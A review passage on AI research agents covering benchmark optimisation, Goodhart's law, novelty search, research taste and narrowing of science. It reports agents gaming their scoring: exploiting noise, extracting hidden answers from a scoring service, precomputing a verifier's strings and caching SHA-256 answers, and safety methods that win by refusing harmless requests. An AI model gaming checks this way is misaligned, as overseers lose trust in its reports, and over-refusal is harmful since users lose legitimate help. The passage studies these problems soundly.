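As a human baseline, 28 researchers with experience in AI safety had up to eight hours per idea to propose methods for seven of the failures. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching. But the researchers submitted their ideas without seeing any scores and could not revise them, while the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 scored attempts. Chen and colleagues do not treat this as a direct comparison. The result may be due as much to the chance to test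 150 methods as to the quality of the agents' ideas.

Other experiments in the same study show how much the results depended on the choice of benchmarks. Three teams worked on jailbreaks with one benchmark each, and all three raised their scores. When Chen and colleagues tested each team's winning method on three benchmarks the team had not used, the average change was close to zero. Some methods did well simply by making the model refuse more requests, including harmless ones. On HarmBench, methods that failed a check for excessive refusal closed 80% of the distance, compared with 29% for those that passed, so the score alone would have favoured a less useful model.

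A higher score did not always mean a safer model, even with several benchmarks. For two failures, Chen and colleagues audited methods from different places in the ranking. Petri rates each model from 1 to 10, where lower is safer.

| Method audited | Deception | Prompt injection |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 7.5 | 8.7 |
| Near the bottom of the ranking | 8.1 | 7.8 |
| 10th percentile | 7.0 | 5.6 |
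| Near the middle | 5.4 | 2.5 |
| Winner | 5.7 | 2.1 |

In a prompt injection attack, someone hides instructions in the material a model is processing. For both failures, the methods near the middle of the ranking brought almost all of the improvement, and further work to reach the top added little or nothing. The methods near the middle may already have gained all they could from the benchmarks, or the small models may have been about as safe as they could become. The audit ratings may also have still been improving, but too slowly to detect. Four methods per failure are too few to decide between these explanations.

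In a smaller experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 worked on an early version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8, which had not yet had most of its alignment training. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, it closed 65% of the safety gap, against 72% for the released model. This is a much better result than the weak-to-strong project got on a production-grade model. However, the agent was optimising the Petri score, so Petri was not the independent test it had been in the main study.

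Chen and colleagues' monitor caught cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, and none of these became a reported method. Most of the 39 tried to exploit noise in the scoring. Anthropic is cautiously optimistic that the monitor caught most of the cheating, because the model's intentions still tend to appear in its written reasoning, but warns that this might not hold for future models.

The study gives good evidence that agents can reduce failures that people already know how to measure. It gives less evidence about failures too new or rare to have a benchmark, because the agents would have nothing to optimise. Some failures may appear only when a model has worked on a task for days, so each test of a method would take far longer than the half-hour training runs here. Chen and colleagues also did not test whether the improvements survive extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks, which a company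 might well do afterwards.

### Parallel agents and the loss of diversity

Running many agents at once is less useful if they all try the same thing. Wen and colleagues measured this by having Claude sort each idea into one of eleven families of methods, such as self-training, in which a model learns from labels it has produced itself. They then computed the Shannon entropy of the ideas under study at each step:

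H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

Here pᵢ is the share of agents working on family i. H is log₂ 9, or about 3.2 bits, if nine agents work on nine different families, and 0 if they all work on the same one.

When the nine agents were not assigned directions, they soon concentrated on a few families of approaches, an effect that Wen and colleagues call entropy collapse. The researchers avoided it by giving each agent a different and deliberately vague starting point, such as using interpretability tools or reweighting the training data. Agents with assigned directions improved faster and finished with a higher PGR. The undirected agents still reached almost triple the human baseline, according to Anthropic.

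More specific guidance did not work as well. During development, Wen and colleagues tried having Claude write a large pool of concrete research ideas in advance. The pool was heavily skewed towards self-training, and many ideas that sounded principled proved ineffective when the agents tried them.

Chen and colleagues found less benefit from varied starting points. In one experiment on jailbreaks, one team of five agents started with five different ideas from human researchers, while other teams shared one human idea or had none. The team with five ideas began with an entropy of 1.9 bits, against 1.5 for a team with one shared idea, but this difference disappeared within about 20 methods. In the second half of the run, all three kinds of team were near 0.4 bits. The teams without human ideas finished slightly ahead, but the difference was within the margin of error.

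The two studies are hard to reconcile fully. Chen and colleagues ran each kind of team seven times, whereas Wen and colleagues compared one team of nine with another, so some of the benefit Wen and colleagues saw could be luck. The studies also used different problems. Alignment failures have well-known remedies in a large published literature, and the agents tended to adopt whichever remedy was most common there. For sycophancy, 98% of their methods used the same published technique, and they kept raising the score by refining it. Weak-to-strong supervision had no equally good remedy for agents to adopt.

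A lack of variety can also cause agents to miss improvements that the score doesn't measure. Chen and colleagues ran two searches in which an AI judge admitted only methods it considered surprising. For power seeking, the best surprising method had the same benchmark score as the best ordinary one but did much better in the Petri audit. For sycophancy, the surprising method had a higher score but did worse in the audit. Novelty therefore didn't guarantee a better method, but the agents' usual approach had missed at least one that was safer and scored just as well.

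### When hill-climbing works and when it stalls

*FML-bench* (Zou, Lam and colleagues, 2026) compared the search strategies of six research agents on 18 machine-learning tasks. All six used the same language model and had 100 attempts at each task. The paper measured improvement over an existing method as a share of the distance between the worst and best possible scores.

*Autoresearch*, which drops every change that doesn't immediately raise the score, averaged 0.192. The AI Scientist v2, a far more elaborate agent that keeps several lines of work open and returns to the most promising, averaged 0.193. The other four agents averaged less. But the two leaders did well on different tasks. The AI Scientist v2 scored 0.113 to *autoresearch*'s 0.003 on a task about learning to represent images, while *autoresearch* scored 0.575 to The AI Scientist v2's 0.482 on a privacy task.

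Zou and colleagues attribute this to how common improvements are. On some tasks, many small changes to the code raise the score, and a hill-climber can add them one at a time. On others, most changes fail and progress requires a different approach, which may not raise the score at first. A hill-climber discards such an approach after its first poor result. The mathematical conjectures in the previous section are an extreme case, since an unfinished proof has no score.

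To test the explanation, Zou and colleagues built an agent that starts as a hill-climber and opens several branches once its score has stopped improving for a while. It averaged 0.208, the best result, but the margin is small, and they tested it on the same 18 tasks that had suggested the idea. They also waited until they had seen the results to divide the tasks into those with many opportunities for improvement and those with few. The explanation is plausible but needs a test on new tasks.

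An earlier version of the benchmark, *FML-bench* (2025), found that agents with more varied solutions tended to do better when they used the same language model. In the larger 2026 comparison, the variety of an agent's solutions had almost no correlation with its final result. Agents did better if they improved early and moved far from the starting code in a consistent direction.

Agents can also search for better search strategies. Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents*, had one agent rewrite the code of another over eight days. The second agent began as a kind of simple hill-climber, always working from its best solution so far. It could see one set of scores while it worked on a task, but the system used a separate, hidden set to choose between versions of the agent. Seven of the 99 proposed rewrites were improvements, including a new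 search policy and better management of the agent's memory.

The average hidden score rose from 0.703 to 0.778, compared with 0.749 for an agent Weco AI had developed over two years. The final version also matched or beat Weco's agent on four outside benchmarks, including FML-bench. On another set of tasks, the rate of reward hacking fell from 55% to 32%, although nobody had selected for this. Two further runs found only two and four improvements, so the pace of progress varies. Every task in the project had a metric, and the results show better optimisation but not better judgement about which problems to work on.

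### From having ideas to designing evaluations

Wen and colleagues' claim that the bottleneck is moving to designing evaluations depends partly on how much "research taste", an intuitive sense of which ideas will work, matters. Anthropic suggests that if agents can run many experiments cheaply, they may make up for a lack of taste by making more attempts. The scarce skill would then be setting up experiments whose results people can trust.

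The projects give this claim some support. Wen and colleagues had to find tasks that the agents could not easily hack, and Chen and colleagues had to combine benchmarks, add checks and hide some tests from the agents. Benchmarks also need replacing as improved models make them too easy. Similarly, *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) describes expert users of AlphaEvolve who spent many months working out which constraints and rewards would lead the system to valid solutions.

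Anthropic chose weak-to-strong supervision because it was unusually well suited to automation, and says that most alignment problems are not nearly as neat. It proposes using better weak-to-strong methods to train agents that can evaluate fuzzier work, such as planning a research project. Those methods would have to generalise across domains, and the best one so far recovered less than half of the gap when transferred from chat to code.

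## Why a rising score can stop tracking the research goal

Goodhart's law takes its name from the economist Charles Goodhart. People usually quote it in the words of the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern: "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". The law covers several effects, and two of them matter most within a single research project. If a score contains errors, an agent that keeps the highest-scoring results partly selects for errors in its favour. But even a perfectly accurate score can lead a search into a dead end, because the steps towards the goal may not raise it. Better measurement reduces errors but does nothing about dead ends. (Metrics can also narrow what whole fields study, which the next section discusses.)

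### Selecting on a noisy score

Suppose that each candidate result, such as a new training method, has a true value V that nobody can observe directly. The agent sees only a score

U = V + e

where e is an error independent of V. Both follow normal distributions with mean zero, and their standard deviations are σV and σe. To work out what a candidate with a score of u is worth on average, look for the number k that makes V − kU uncorrelated with U. The covariance of V with U is σV², and the variance of U is σV² + σe². The covariance of V − kU with U is therefore σV² − k(σV² + σe²), which is zero when

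k = σV² / (σV² + σe²)

Because V and U are jointly normal, V − kU is then also independent of U, so its mean is zero whatever the score. It follows that

E[V | U = u] = u · σV² / (σV² + σe²)

The fraction k is the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences in value.

Now suppose σV = 1 and σe = 2, so that errors are typically twice as large as real differences. Then k is 1/5 and the scores have a standard deviation of √5. The largest of 1,000 draws from a normal distribution is on average about 3.24 standard deviations above the mean, so the top score among 1,000 candidates is about 3.24 × √5 ≈ 7.2. The expected true value of that candidate is a fifth of its score, or about 1.4. The highest true value among the candidates is about 3.2, but the agent will rarely pick the candidate that has it.

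Trying more candidates raises the winner's worth only slowly. The best of a million would score about 10.9 and be worth about 2.2. Halving the error with the original 1,000 candidates does slightly better, with a winner worth about 2.3. If errors in repeated tests are independent, testing each candidate four times and averaging the results halves the error. An agent could therefore gain slightly more from 4,000 tests used this way than from testing a million different candidates once each.

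Goodhart's law has only a weak effect in this case. The winner's value is much lower than its score, but a higher score still means a higher expected value. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a paper on the theory of agents, calls the effect "regressional Goodhart" and gives the example of choosing basketball players by height alone. Researchers can correct for it by multiplying each score by k, which gives them a realistic expectation but doesn't change the ranking unless some scores are noisier than others.

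Real optimisation can go worse than this. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) studied language models optimised against a reward model, which predicts how highly people would rate an answer. A separate "gold" reward stood in for the true goal. As optimisation continued, the reward model's score kept rising, but the gold reward rose at first and then fell. The formula doesn't allow such a fall, so the paper concludes that the errors broke the formula's assumptions or that there was another effect.

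### Rare large errors and errors an agent can influence

Heavy-tailed distributions produce many more extreme values than normal distributions, because the probability of exceeding a high value shrinks more slowly than any exponential function. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that when errors are independent of true value and have a sufficiently heavier tail than it does, accepting only higher and higher scores makes the expected true value of what the agent accepts fall back to the average of all candidates. If the independent errors are instead sufficiently light-tailed, and true value has no upper limit, the expected true value rises without limit.

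A very high score requires either an exceptional true value or an exceptional error. If exceptional errors are far more common, they cause almost every very high score. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) shows that score and true value are negatively correlated among the top candidates if the error follows a power law with a thicker tail than the true value's.

A bug in the test code can have a similar effect. Suppose one of the 1,000 candidates in the earlier example triggers a bug that adds 20 to its score. That candidate will almost certainly win, but its expected true value is zero, the same as a randomly chosen candidate's. *AIRA2* (Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues, 2026) reports that this happened to research agents. Faulty evaluation code gave some programs perfect scores, and the search made no further progress.

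It is hard to know in advance which kind of error a score has. Kwa and colleagues examined two reward models and found that the rewards looked mostly normally distributed, which suggests light-tailed errors. But their results about light tails assume independence, which they say seems not to hold in practice.

Errors in the score are not independent when an agent can influence them. Repeating the test then no longer averages them out, because the agent can produce the same error each time. The agents in the weak-to-strong project did this when they extracted hidden answers from the scoring service. More optimisation can also make the research worse, since an agent may find it easier to increase the error than to improve the result.

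### Deceptive objectives and novelty search

A score with no error can still mislead. Lehman and Stanley (2011), in *Abandoning Objectives*, call a problem deceptive if a reasonable search that follows the objective will not reach the goal in a reasonable time. Their example is a finger trap, a woven tube that tightens when someone tries to pull their fingers out. To escape, the person has to push their fingers together first, but a search that rewarded moving them apart would reject that step.

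Their main experiments used a simulated robot in a maze. A small neural network steered the robot using six distance sensors and four sensors for the direction of the goal. The evolutionary algorithm NEAT produced new networks by altering and combining the higher-scoring ones. In the ordinary version, a network scored higher the closer its robot finished to the goal. The mazes had dead ends near the goal, so a robot in a dead end had to move away from the goal before it could reach it.

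In the alternative, novelty search, the score ignored the goal and measured how far the robot had finished from the places where other robots had finished:

ρ(x) = (1/k) Σ dist(x, μᵢ)

Here x is the robot's final position and μ₁ to μₖ are the k nearest final positions, taken from the current robots and an archive of unusual earlier ones. The researchers checked whether a robot had reached the goal only to know when to stop. They also ran a control in which every network received a random score.

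| What the search rewarded | Medium maze solved | Hard maze solved | Hard maze solved with two outer walls removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finishing near the goal | 40 of 40 runs | 3 of 40 | 2 of 100 |
| Finishing somewhere new | 40 of 40 | 39 of 40 | 5 of 100 |
| Nothing (random scores) | 21 of 40 | 4 of 40 | Not tested |

In the hard maze, closeness to the goal was no more useful as a score than a random number. Novelty search was also faster in the medium maze, where it needed 18,274 trials on average, compared with 56,334 for search guided by closeness to the goal.

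Lehman and Stanley also ran novelty search with each robot described only by its distance from the goal instead of its position. This version solved the hard maze in just 11 of 40 runs. The result helps to explain the failure, because two robots can be equally far from the goal but on opposite sides of it, and a single number doesn't record that difference.

Novelty search also did better at teaching a simulated two-legged robot to walk. Over 50 runs, its robots walked 4.04 metres on average in 15 seconds, against 2.88 metres for robots selected for distance. At first, a robot could earn a high novelty score by falling over in a new way. Once the search had tried the simple ways of falling, a robot had to stay upright for a while to do anything new.

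### How far novelty search carries over to research

*Novelty Search and the Problem with Objectives* argues that the more ambitious an objective is, the less informative its gradient (the direction in which the score improves). The discovery of the hot-spring bacterium that later made PCR practical fits this claim. But even if a score can miss important steps, a search for novelty would not necessarily find them.

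The main objection to novelty search is that novelty alone does not scale to large search spaces, and the maze experiments support it. With two outer walls removed, robots could keep earning high novelty scores by wandering off in slightly different directions, and novelty search solved the maze in only 5% of runs. Research resembles the open maze more than the closed one, because an agent can write endless training programs that are new but useless.

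The number of possibilities is only part of the problem. Novelty search still solved the closed hard maze when it compared runs by 200 positions along each route instead of one. The walls helped because a robot had to learn to steer around them before it could reach anywhere new. Research has some constraints of this kind, since code must run and proofs must be valid, but they rule out few bad ideas.

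Novelty search also requires someone to decide what counts as different. In the maze, the researchers measured novelty by final position, which also defines the goal. Explanations of emergent misalignment have no obvious equivalent. Two explanations might be worded differently but predict the same results, or look alike but differ in the one assumption that matters. Lehman and Stanley accept that novelty can be hard to define in some fields, and they caution against concluding that novelty search is simply better.

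Studies of research agents give the idea only partial support. In *FML-bench*, the hill-climber stalled on tasks where most changes failed, as one would expect from a deceptive objective. But OpenEvolve, the agent with the most varied solutions, stayed closest to the starting code and ranked in the middle. *Heuresis* (2026) compares six search strategies for research agents, including several that deliberately preserve variety. *Beyond Final Scores* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) cites *Heuresis* as evidence that original ideas remain rare even when the search aims for novelty.

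Language models differ from random mutation in ways that may explain this. They can go straight to a known method without passing through a series of poor results, so deception may be less of an obstacle. But they draw heavily on published work, so they may stay close to it even when asked for something new.

Combining novelty search with search guided by the score seems more practical than novelty search alone. *Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent* suggests that most hypotheses should build on the best version so far. The rest would try a neglected direction, return to an earlier branch or combine two ideas that had failed separately. At fixed intervals, the agent would also have to try a mechanism it had never used, even if it seemed unlikely to work. These proposals come from one run and are untested.

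### How agents reach high scores

Li and colleagues give the most detailed account of what produces agents' scores. They used 36 tasks from the AutoLab benchmark: 15 on speeding up software, 10 puzzles, 7 on developing AI models and 4 on writing code for graphics processors. Each task gives an agent a working but deliberately poor program and 2 to 12 hours to improve it. A verifier then scores the result from 0 to 1 by comparing it with the starting program and an expert's solution.

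Seven models attempted every task three times on the same scaffold, for a total of 756 runs. Model use for the whole study, including several further experiments, cost about $100,000. Claude Opus 4.7 had the highest average score, 0.739, and DeepSeek V4 Pro the lowest, 0.502. The gap shrank from 0.237 to 0.122 when only the best of each model's three attempts at a task was counted, so the weaker models could often find good solutions, but less reliably.

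The evaluation also included fixed-rule measures of parts of the process. All seven models were good at turning their ideas into working code, scoring 0.880 to 0.967, but they scored only 0.473 to 0.612 on choosing directions that led quickly to a strong result.

To see whether the solutions contained new ideas, Li and colleagues took the best of every three attempts, which gave them 252 solutions. Claude Opus 4.8 read each solution's code changes, version history and agent journal, then put it into one of eight categories, such as changing only numerical settings or replacing a simple method with a textbook algorithm. A solution counted as novel only if its central idea lay clearly outside the standard techniques for the task. The researchers then checked by hand every solution that Opus had labelled novel.

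The largest category, with 111 solutions, combined several known techniques. Sixteen solutions exploited shortcuts specific to the evaluator, eight of them from GPT-5.5. Only three solutions were novel, one each from GLM-5.2, Kimi K2.7 Code and LongCat 2.0. Kimi's predicted the next frame of a video by estimating motion and warping the previous frame to match. Even these three used familiar components in a way that suited the task.

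One of the shortcuts came from a task about edit distance, the number of single-character changes needed to turn one string into another. The agent had to compute it quickly for a million pairs of strings. It worked out how the verifier generated its random strings, computed all the answers during the warm-up and looked them up during the timed run. The program got a perfect score, but its speed depended on knowing the strings in advance.

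Agents can also carry shortcuts from one task to another. In a separate experiment, each model wrote down lessons from one task and used them on others. Gemini 3.1 Pro recorded a trick it called "semantic mocking". On a task to speed up SHA-256, a standard cryptographic calculation, it then stored an answer during the warm-up and returned it during the timed test. Its best score rose by 0.620 although the calculation was no faster.

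The researchers found sixteen shortcuts and three new ideas partly because of how they counted. They classified any exploitation of the verifier as a shortcut, however original, and instructed the judge to reject novelty when in doubt. Their manual check could only reduce the number of novel solutions. Choosing the highest-scoring of three attempts also favours shortcuts, just as choosing the best of 1,000 candidates favours one with a lucky bug. Most of the tasks had well-known solutions, so the agents had little need for new ones, and Li and colleagues caution that the result may not extend to more open-ended discovery. Still, with a gap this large, a high score on such tasks is poor evidence of a new idea.

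Noise can also mislead an agent within a single run. In one task, a DeepSeek agent had to choose training examples that would make a model better at following instructions. It tested its choices on only 50 prompts, which gave a standard error of about 0.07. One selection scored 0.52, compared with 0.48 for the untrained model, and the agent spent six more rounds trying to match or beat it. When it later tested on all 541 prompts, it found that none of its selections had improved the model.

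A better approach can easily score below a worse but more polished one at first. In another run, a DeepSeek agent tried a stronger algorithm once, found it slow and abandoned it. The researchers then restarted the task from the same code with the agent's memory erased. This time the agent tried the algorithm again, implemented it correctly and overtook the original run.

A simple instruction sometimes helps when an agent gets stuck. In one modified scaffold, the agent had to consider after every five versions whether progress had stalled and, if so, try a larger change. One agent then switched from Python to C, and its score rose from about 0.37 to 0.68. The modified scaffold did not clearly improve results on unrelated kinds of tasks.

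### Remedies and their limits

The most common safeguard is a held-out test, which uses data not used in the search. In the example with 1,000 candidates, a second test with a fresh error would give the winner an expected score of 1.4 instead of 7.2. The researcher would learn that most of the first score was luck, but not which candidate had a true score of 3.2. If an agent uses the held-out data to choose among many candidates, the problem recurs. *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (2026) examines why the resulting gap between reported and real performance usually stays small in machine-learning research.

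Hambardzumyan and colleagues tested a stricter arrangement on 30 Kaggle competitions, which are contests in building predictive models. In the ordinary arrangement, agents split the data and calculated their own validation scores. They reached the 56.8th percentile of the competition rankings after 24 hours and were at the 56.3rd after 72. In the stricter arrangement, a separate program scored every candidate on the same hidden data, and the final candidate was chosen using a second hidden set. These agents reached the 71.8th percentile after 24 hours and the 76.0th after 72.

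The second hidden set made little difference, since agents did almost as well when the final choice used the same data as the search. Hambardzumyan and colleagues therefore attribute the earlier stagnation to inconsistent measurements, such as lucky splits of the data, rather than to agents memorising the validation set. They warn that true overfitting may still appear as agents get more computing power.

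Testing on several data sets reduces errors that differ between them, but not errors they share. With n tests, the earlier fraction becomes

k = σV² / (σV² + σs² + σe²/n)

where σs is the standard deviation of the shared error. If σV = 1, σe = 2 and σs = 1, four tests give k = 1/3, and no number of tests can raise it above 1/2. Several benchmarks for jailbreaks would share an error if they all rewarded a model for refusing harmless requests, for example. A second metric can guard against this kind of trade-off. One AutoLab task rewards better performance on visual mathematics but gives a score of zero if the model loses more than 10% of its accuracy on general questions about images. Such a check protects only the abilities that someone thought to measure.

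Hiding the metric makes some shortcuts impossible. The agent in the edit-distance task could prepare its answers only because it could predict the strings. But an agent needs some feedback to improve its work, and each score it receives reveals a little about the hidden test. Hiding a poor proxy also doesn't make it more relevant to the goal.

None of these measures helps with a deceptive objective. Even a hidden, perfectly accurate distance score would have led the robots into the same dead ends in the hard maze. Researchers can instead change the metric, for example by setting a series of easier tasks that lead towards the goal. Lehman and Stanley point out that this requires knowing the intermediate steps in advance, which may be impossible for an ambitious goal. Li and colleagues call for tasks that reward novelty, validity and generality as well as performance. But a novelty score would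 be another proxy, and their own classification needed people to check it.

Changing the metric during a search also makes old and new scores hard to compare, whereas the agents in the Kaggle experiment improved steadily under a fixed one. A team could keep the metric fixed during each search and revise it between searches, but someone would still have to notice when it had stopped reflecting progress, because the score itself would not show this.

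## How the need for a metric affects which questions are asked

A metric can influence research before a project begins. If the best tools work only on questions with a measurable target, researchers may choose more of those questions and neglect others. This could narrow research even if every metric were accurate and no agent exploited one.

### The McNamara fallacy

Bisht and colleagues describe this tendency as a case of the McNamara fallacy. The name refers to Robert McNamara, the US defence secretary who judged progress in the Vietnam War partly by counting enemy dead. An institution that commits the fallacy starts by measuring what is easy to measure and disregarding what it cannot quantify. Later it presumes that the unmeasured things are unimportant, and in the end it declares that they don't exist. As applied to AI in science, the argument runs roughly as follows:

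1. Machine learning needs a number to optimise, such as a loss or a reward, and often a large data set in a convenient format.
2. Many important questions offer neither.
3. Researchers with a powerful tool tend to choose questions that suit it.
4. Therefore, as AI tools spread, research shifts towards questions that are easy to measure and rich in data, whether or not they are the most important ones.

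Bisht and colleagues support the third premise with a distinction from the study of innovation. Under "demand-pull", researchers ask what people need and build tools for it. Under "technology-push", they start with a capable tool and look for problems it can solve. Bisht and colleagues think AI is now used in science almost entirely in the technology-push way. Their example is MatterGen, which generates candidate materials with whatever property the user specifies. A battery researcher can use it to look for materials with high conductivity, but must already know whether low conductivity is what limits batteries.

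The conclusion can be true even if nobody commits the fallacy. A researcher may believe that an unmeasurable question matters more and still choose a measurable one because an agent can make quick progress on it. For instance, the researchers who had agents reduce ten alignment failures chose failures with public benchmarks, but did not claim that other failures were less important.

The first premise is weaker for language-model agents than for older methods. A network that predicts crystal structures cannot learn without a loss function, and AlphaEvolve cannot run without a scoring function. Companies also use numerical signals to train language models, but a trained model can work on a question that has no score, as the refutation of the exponential time hypothesis showed. With such agents, the pressure to choose measurable questions comes more from users, who can leave an agent unattended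 for longer if a program checks its work.

### Evidence from 41 million papers

The main evidence for narrowing comes from *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus* (Hao, Xu and colleagues, 2024). A later version, published in Nature in 2026, covers 41.3 million papers from 1980 to 2025 in biology, medicine, chemistry, physics, materials science and geology. Hao and colleagues left out computer science and mathematics because many researchers in those fields develop AI methods rather than apply them.

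BERT, an early language model, was trained to recognise from titles and abstracts which papers used AI. It identified 310,957 papers, or 0.75% of the total. Twelve experts labelled a sample of 1,320 papers, and BERT's F1 score against their majority verdicts was 0.875. F1 has a maximum of 1 and falls if a model misses AI papers or wrongly includes others.

| Result | What it compares |
|---|---|
| 3.02 times more papers and 4.84 times more citations | Yearly figures for scientists who use AI and those who don't |
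| 1.37 years sooner | The time junior scientists in each group take to lead their first project |
| 4.63% less ground covered | The spread of topics in batches of AI papers and of other papers |
| 22% less engagement | How often papers that cite the same AI or non-AI paper also cite each other |

To measure the spread of topics, Hao and colleagues used a model that turns each paper into a list of 768 numbers, so that papers on similar subjects lie close together. They then measured the "diameter" of the region each batch of papers occupied. The AI papers covered a narrower range of topics in all six disciplines, and in more than 70% of over two hundred subfields.

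The engagement figure also comes from papers, not from watching scientists work together. Papers that build on the same AI study tend not to cite one another, although as a group they cover a slightly wider range of topics than papers that build on a non-AI study. Hao and colleagues therefore think the narrowing comes from AI papers crowding around the same popular problems, which they call "collective hill-climbing", and not from each AI paper leading to narrower work.

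The 4.63% figure compares the range of topics in AI papers with the range in other papers. Hao and colleagues summarise it as AI adoption shrinking the range of topics that scientists study, and Bisht and colleagues repeat this. But AI papers could cover a narrower range than others without narrowing science as a whole, especially when they are under 1% of the total. Science would narrow only if scientists gave up other topics to write them. Some of the difference may also have little to do with AI, because papers that share any single method, such as electron microscopy, might cover a narrower range than the rest of their field.

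Hao and colleagues acknowledge that their study also cannot fully establish cause. Scientists chose for themselves whether to use AI, and the more ambitious or better equipped may have adopted it sooner and would have published more anyway. The same advantage appeared among scientists with similar early careers, which makes this explanation less likely but doesn't rule it out. The concentration of topics could also have led to AI use rather than resulted from it, because a field that already concentrates on a few well-documented problems has more data and so might attract AI.

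They found that a topic's popularity, earlier impact and funding priority had almost no relation to scientists' use of AI, but the availability of data appeared to be a major factor. This supports the first premise's claim about data, but supports its claim about metrics only indirectly. Data and metrics often go together, though, since anyone with a large set of labelled examples can hold some back and use them to score a model.

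Most of the data predate research agents. The most common methods in the AI papers include support vector machines and convolutional neural networks, which need prepared data sets and do one narrow task each. Hao and colleagues date the era of generative AI from 2023 and call their analysis of it preliminary. They also miss any scientist who used a chatbot without mentioning it in the title or abstract. Agents that can gather their own data might weaken the attraction of data-rich topics, or strengthen it by making measurable work much easier.

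### The variety of models' ideas

People still choose the broad directions of most research. According to *rTaste* (2026), the evaluation group METR found no evidence that any of four leading AI companies relied on agents to set research agendas. Import AI (2026), a newsletter on AI research, describes proposing directions as the only meaningful role people played in the weak-to-strong project, though they also built the metric and disqualified the entries that cheated. If agents chose the questions, they might escape the habits of human researchers, or they might all choose the same questions.

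Bisht and colleagues tested this in an experiment called the "hypothesis hivemind". They used 12 models from Anthropic, Google, Moonshot AI and OpenAI and about a hundred papers, half on AI for materials science and half on biology. In one task, each model read a summary of a paper's experiments and had to infer the hypothesis behind them. This task has a right answer, so the models should agree. In the other, each model read the whole paper and proposed new hypotheses to extend it, which allows many different answers. Each model answered ten times per paper and task, and Bisht and colleagues measured how similar the answers were in meaning.

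On the open task, repeated answers from one model had a similarity of 0.72 for the materials papers and 0.76 for the biology papers, where 1 means identical. Between models from different companies, the similarity was 0.64 for materials and 0.69 for biology, so changing to another company's model made only a small difference.

They also calculated the Vendi score, which estimates how many distinct ideas a set contains:

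V = exp(−Σ λᵢ ln λᵢ)

The λᵢ are the eigenvalues of the table of similarities between the ideas, divided by the number of ideas. Ten identical ideas score 1, and ten ideas with nothing in common score 10. For the materials papers, ten hypotheses from a single model scored 2.9, and taking one hypothesis from each of ten models raised the score only to 3.6. For biology, the score rose from 2.6 to 3.1.

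Bisht and colleagues suspect that preference training, in which companies adjust a model towards answers that human raters like, is the cause. The experiment's results are consistent with this, but it did not compare models before and after such training. It also had no human participants for comparison. Ten scientists who each proposed an extension of the same paper would also share much of its subject and vocabulary, so the scores alone don't show that models' proposals are less varied than people's.

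Chen, Zhao and Cohan (2026) compared research ideas from people and nine models in *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas*. For each of 11,683 published papers, they found four to eight earlier works that had probably inspired it, then asked each model to propose a new idea based on those works' titles and abstracts. The motivation for 47% to 64% of the models' ideas was to connect separate lines of research, compared with 12% of the human ideas. People more often set out to explain something, measure it or find out where it fails.

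Some of this difference may come from the set-up. The models were prompted to look for gaps across the papers they were given, which encourages proposals to combine those papers. The human ideas had also passed peer review, while the models' ideas were unfiltered. Still, the pattern appeared in every model and in both machine learning and the natural sciences.

A lack of variety matters more for a whole field than for one project. Bisht and colleagues accept that individual scientists are biased and often wrong, but point out that others criticise them and try to replicate their results. If models share most of their assumptions, asking a second model is a poor substitute for that criticism.

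### Research taste

Researchers call the ability to choose well among possible questions and experiments "taste". *TastyBench*, a forum post about measuring it, distinguishes strategic taste from tactical taste. Strategic taste is the ability to choose a good problem and notice which anomalies deserve investigation. Tactical taste is the ability to design experiments and interpret their results once the problem is chosen.

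The best results for AI are in tactical taste. Jaffe and Sherburn (2026), in *TasteVal*, tested 20 models on eight problems in AI research, each with a score. The model being tested decided which experiments to run, while another agent wrote and ran the code, so programming skill had less effect on the result. Twenty-four human experts worked under the same conditions, and the best human attempt at each problem became the baseline. The main measure is

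compute multiplier = expert's computing time / model's computing time

with both times measured up to the same score. If an expert needs 40 hours on a graphics processor to reach a score and a model needs 20, the multiplier is 2. Claude Opus 5.5 had an average multiplier of 2.3, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37, so it was more efficient than the best experts. An average run cost $282, compared with $9,123 for a human expert. GPT-4, from 2023, had a multiplier of 0.03.

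*TasteVal* doesn't measure the ability to choose problems, which Jaffe and Sherburn also regard as part of taste. Its results may also depend on the model having a score to work with. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring rule and all scores from the model on four of the problems, the multiplier of Claude Opus 5.0 fell from 1.12 to 0.54. With only four problems, the drop was not statistically significant, and the comparison was unfair to the model because the experts had been able to use the score.

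Jaffe and Sherburn also looked for original ideas in 540 of the models' final submissions. Most used standard methods with tuned settings or combined published methods. Neither the models' submissions nor the experts' contained a structural component that was new to the literature, so originality may not distinguish people from models on problems like these.

Experimental biology is harder for models. *LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026) tested agents on 20 decisions from the records of real laboratories, giving them the information available at the time and asking them to choose the next step. The best two agents, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, met about 41% of the grading criteria. The criteria came from what the laboratory had decided, so an agent that chose a different but equally good experiment would have lost marks.

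To test strategic taste, someone has to compare the value of questions. Hall and Myers tried to do this for the study of American politics in *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?* (2026), using a test called SnyderBench. They asked each of 19 models, from GPT-3.5 to Claude Fable 5.2, to write 15 proposals, each with an important causal question and a study that could answer it. As examples of good taste, they gave the models summaries of 22 papers by the political economist James Snyder, Hall's doctoral advisor.

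Doctoral students and AI graders then compared each proposal with a condensed version of one of Snyder's highly cited papers, without knowing which was which. They judged which design would answer its own question more convincingly, and which proposal would teach them more about something important, assuming nobody yet knew the answers.

GPT-4's designs beat Snyder's only 9% of the time. Early models tended to compare states that had adopted a policy with states that had not, which may differ in many other ways. Almost all the leading models from 2026 beat Snyder on design, often by finding natural experiments, in which chance or an arbitrary rule determines who is affected. According to 杨's report for the Chinese outlet DoNews, *测试揭示 AI 科研能力分化* (2026), the best model, GPT-6.2 Astra, won 93% of its comparisons. On the value of the questions, no OpenAI model won more than half of its comparisons,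 and only Claude Fable 5.1 was significantly better than Snyder.

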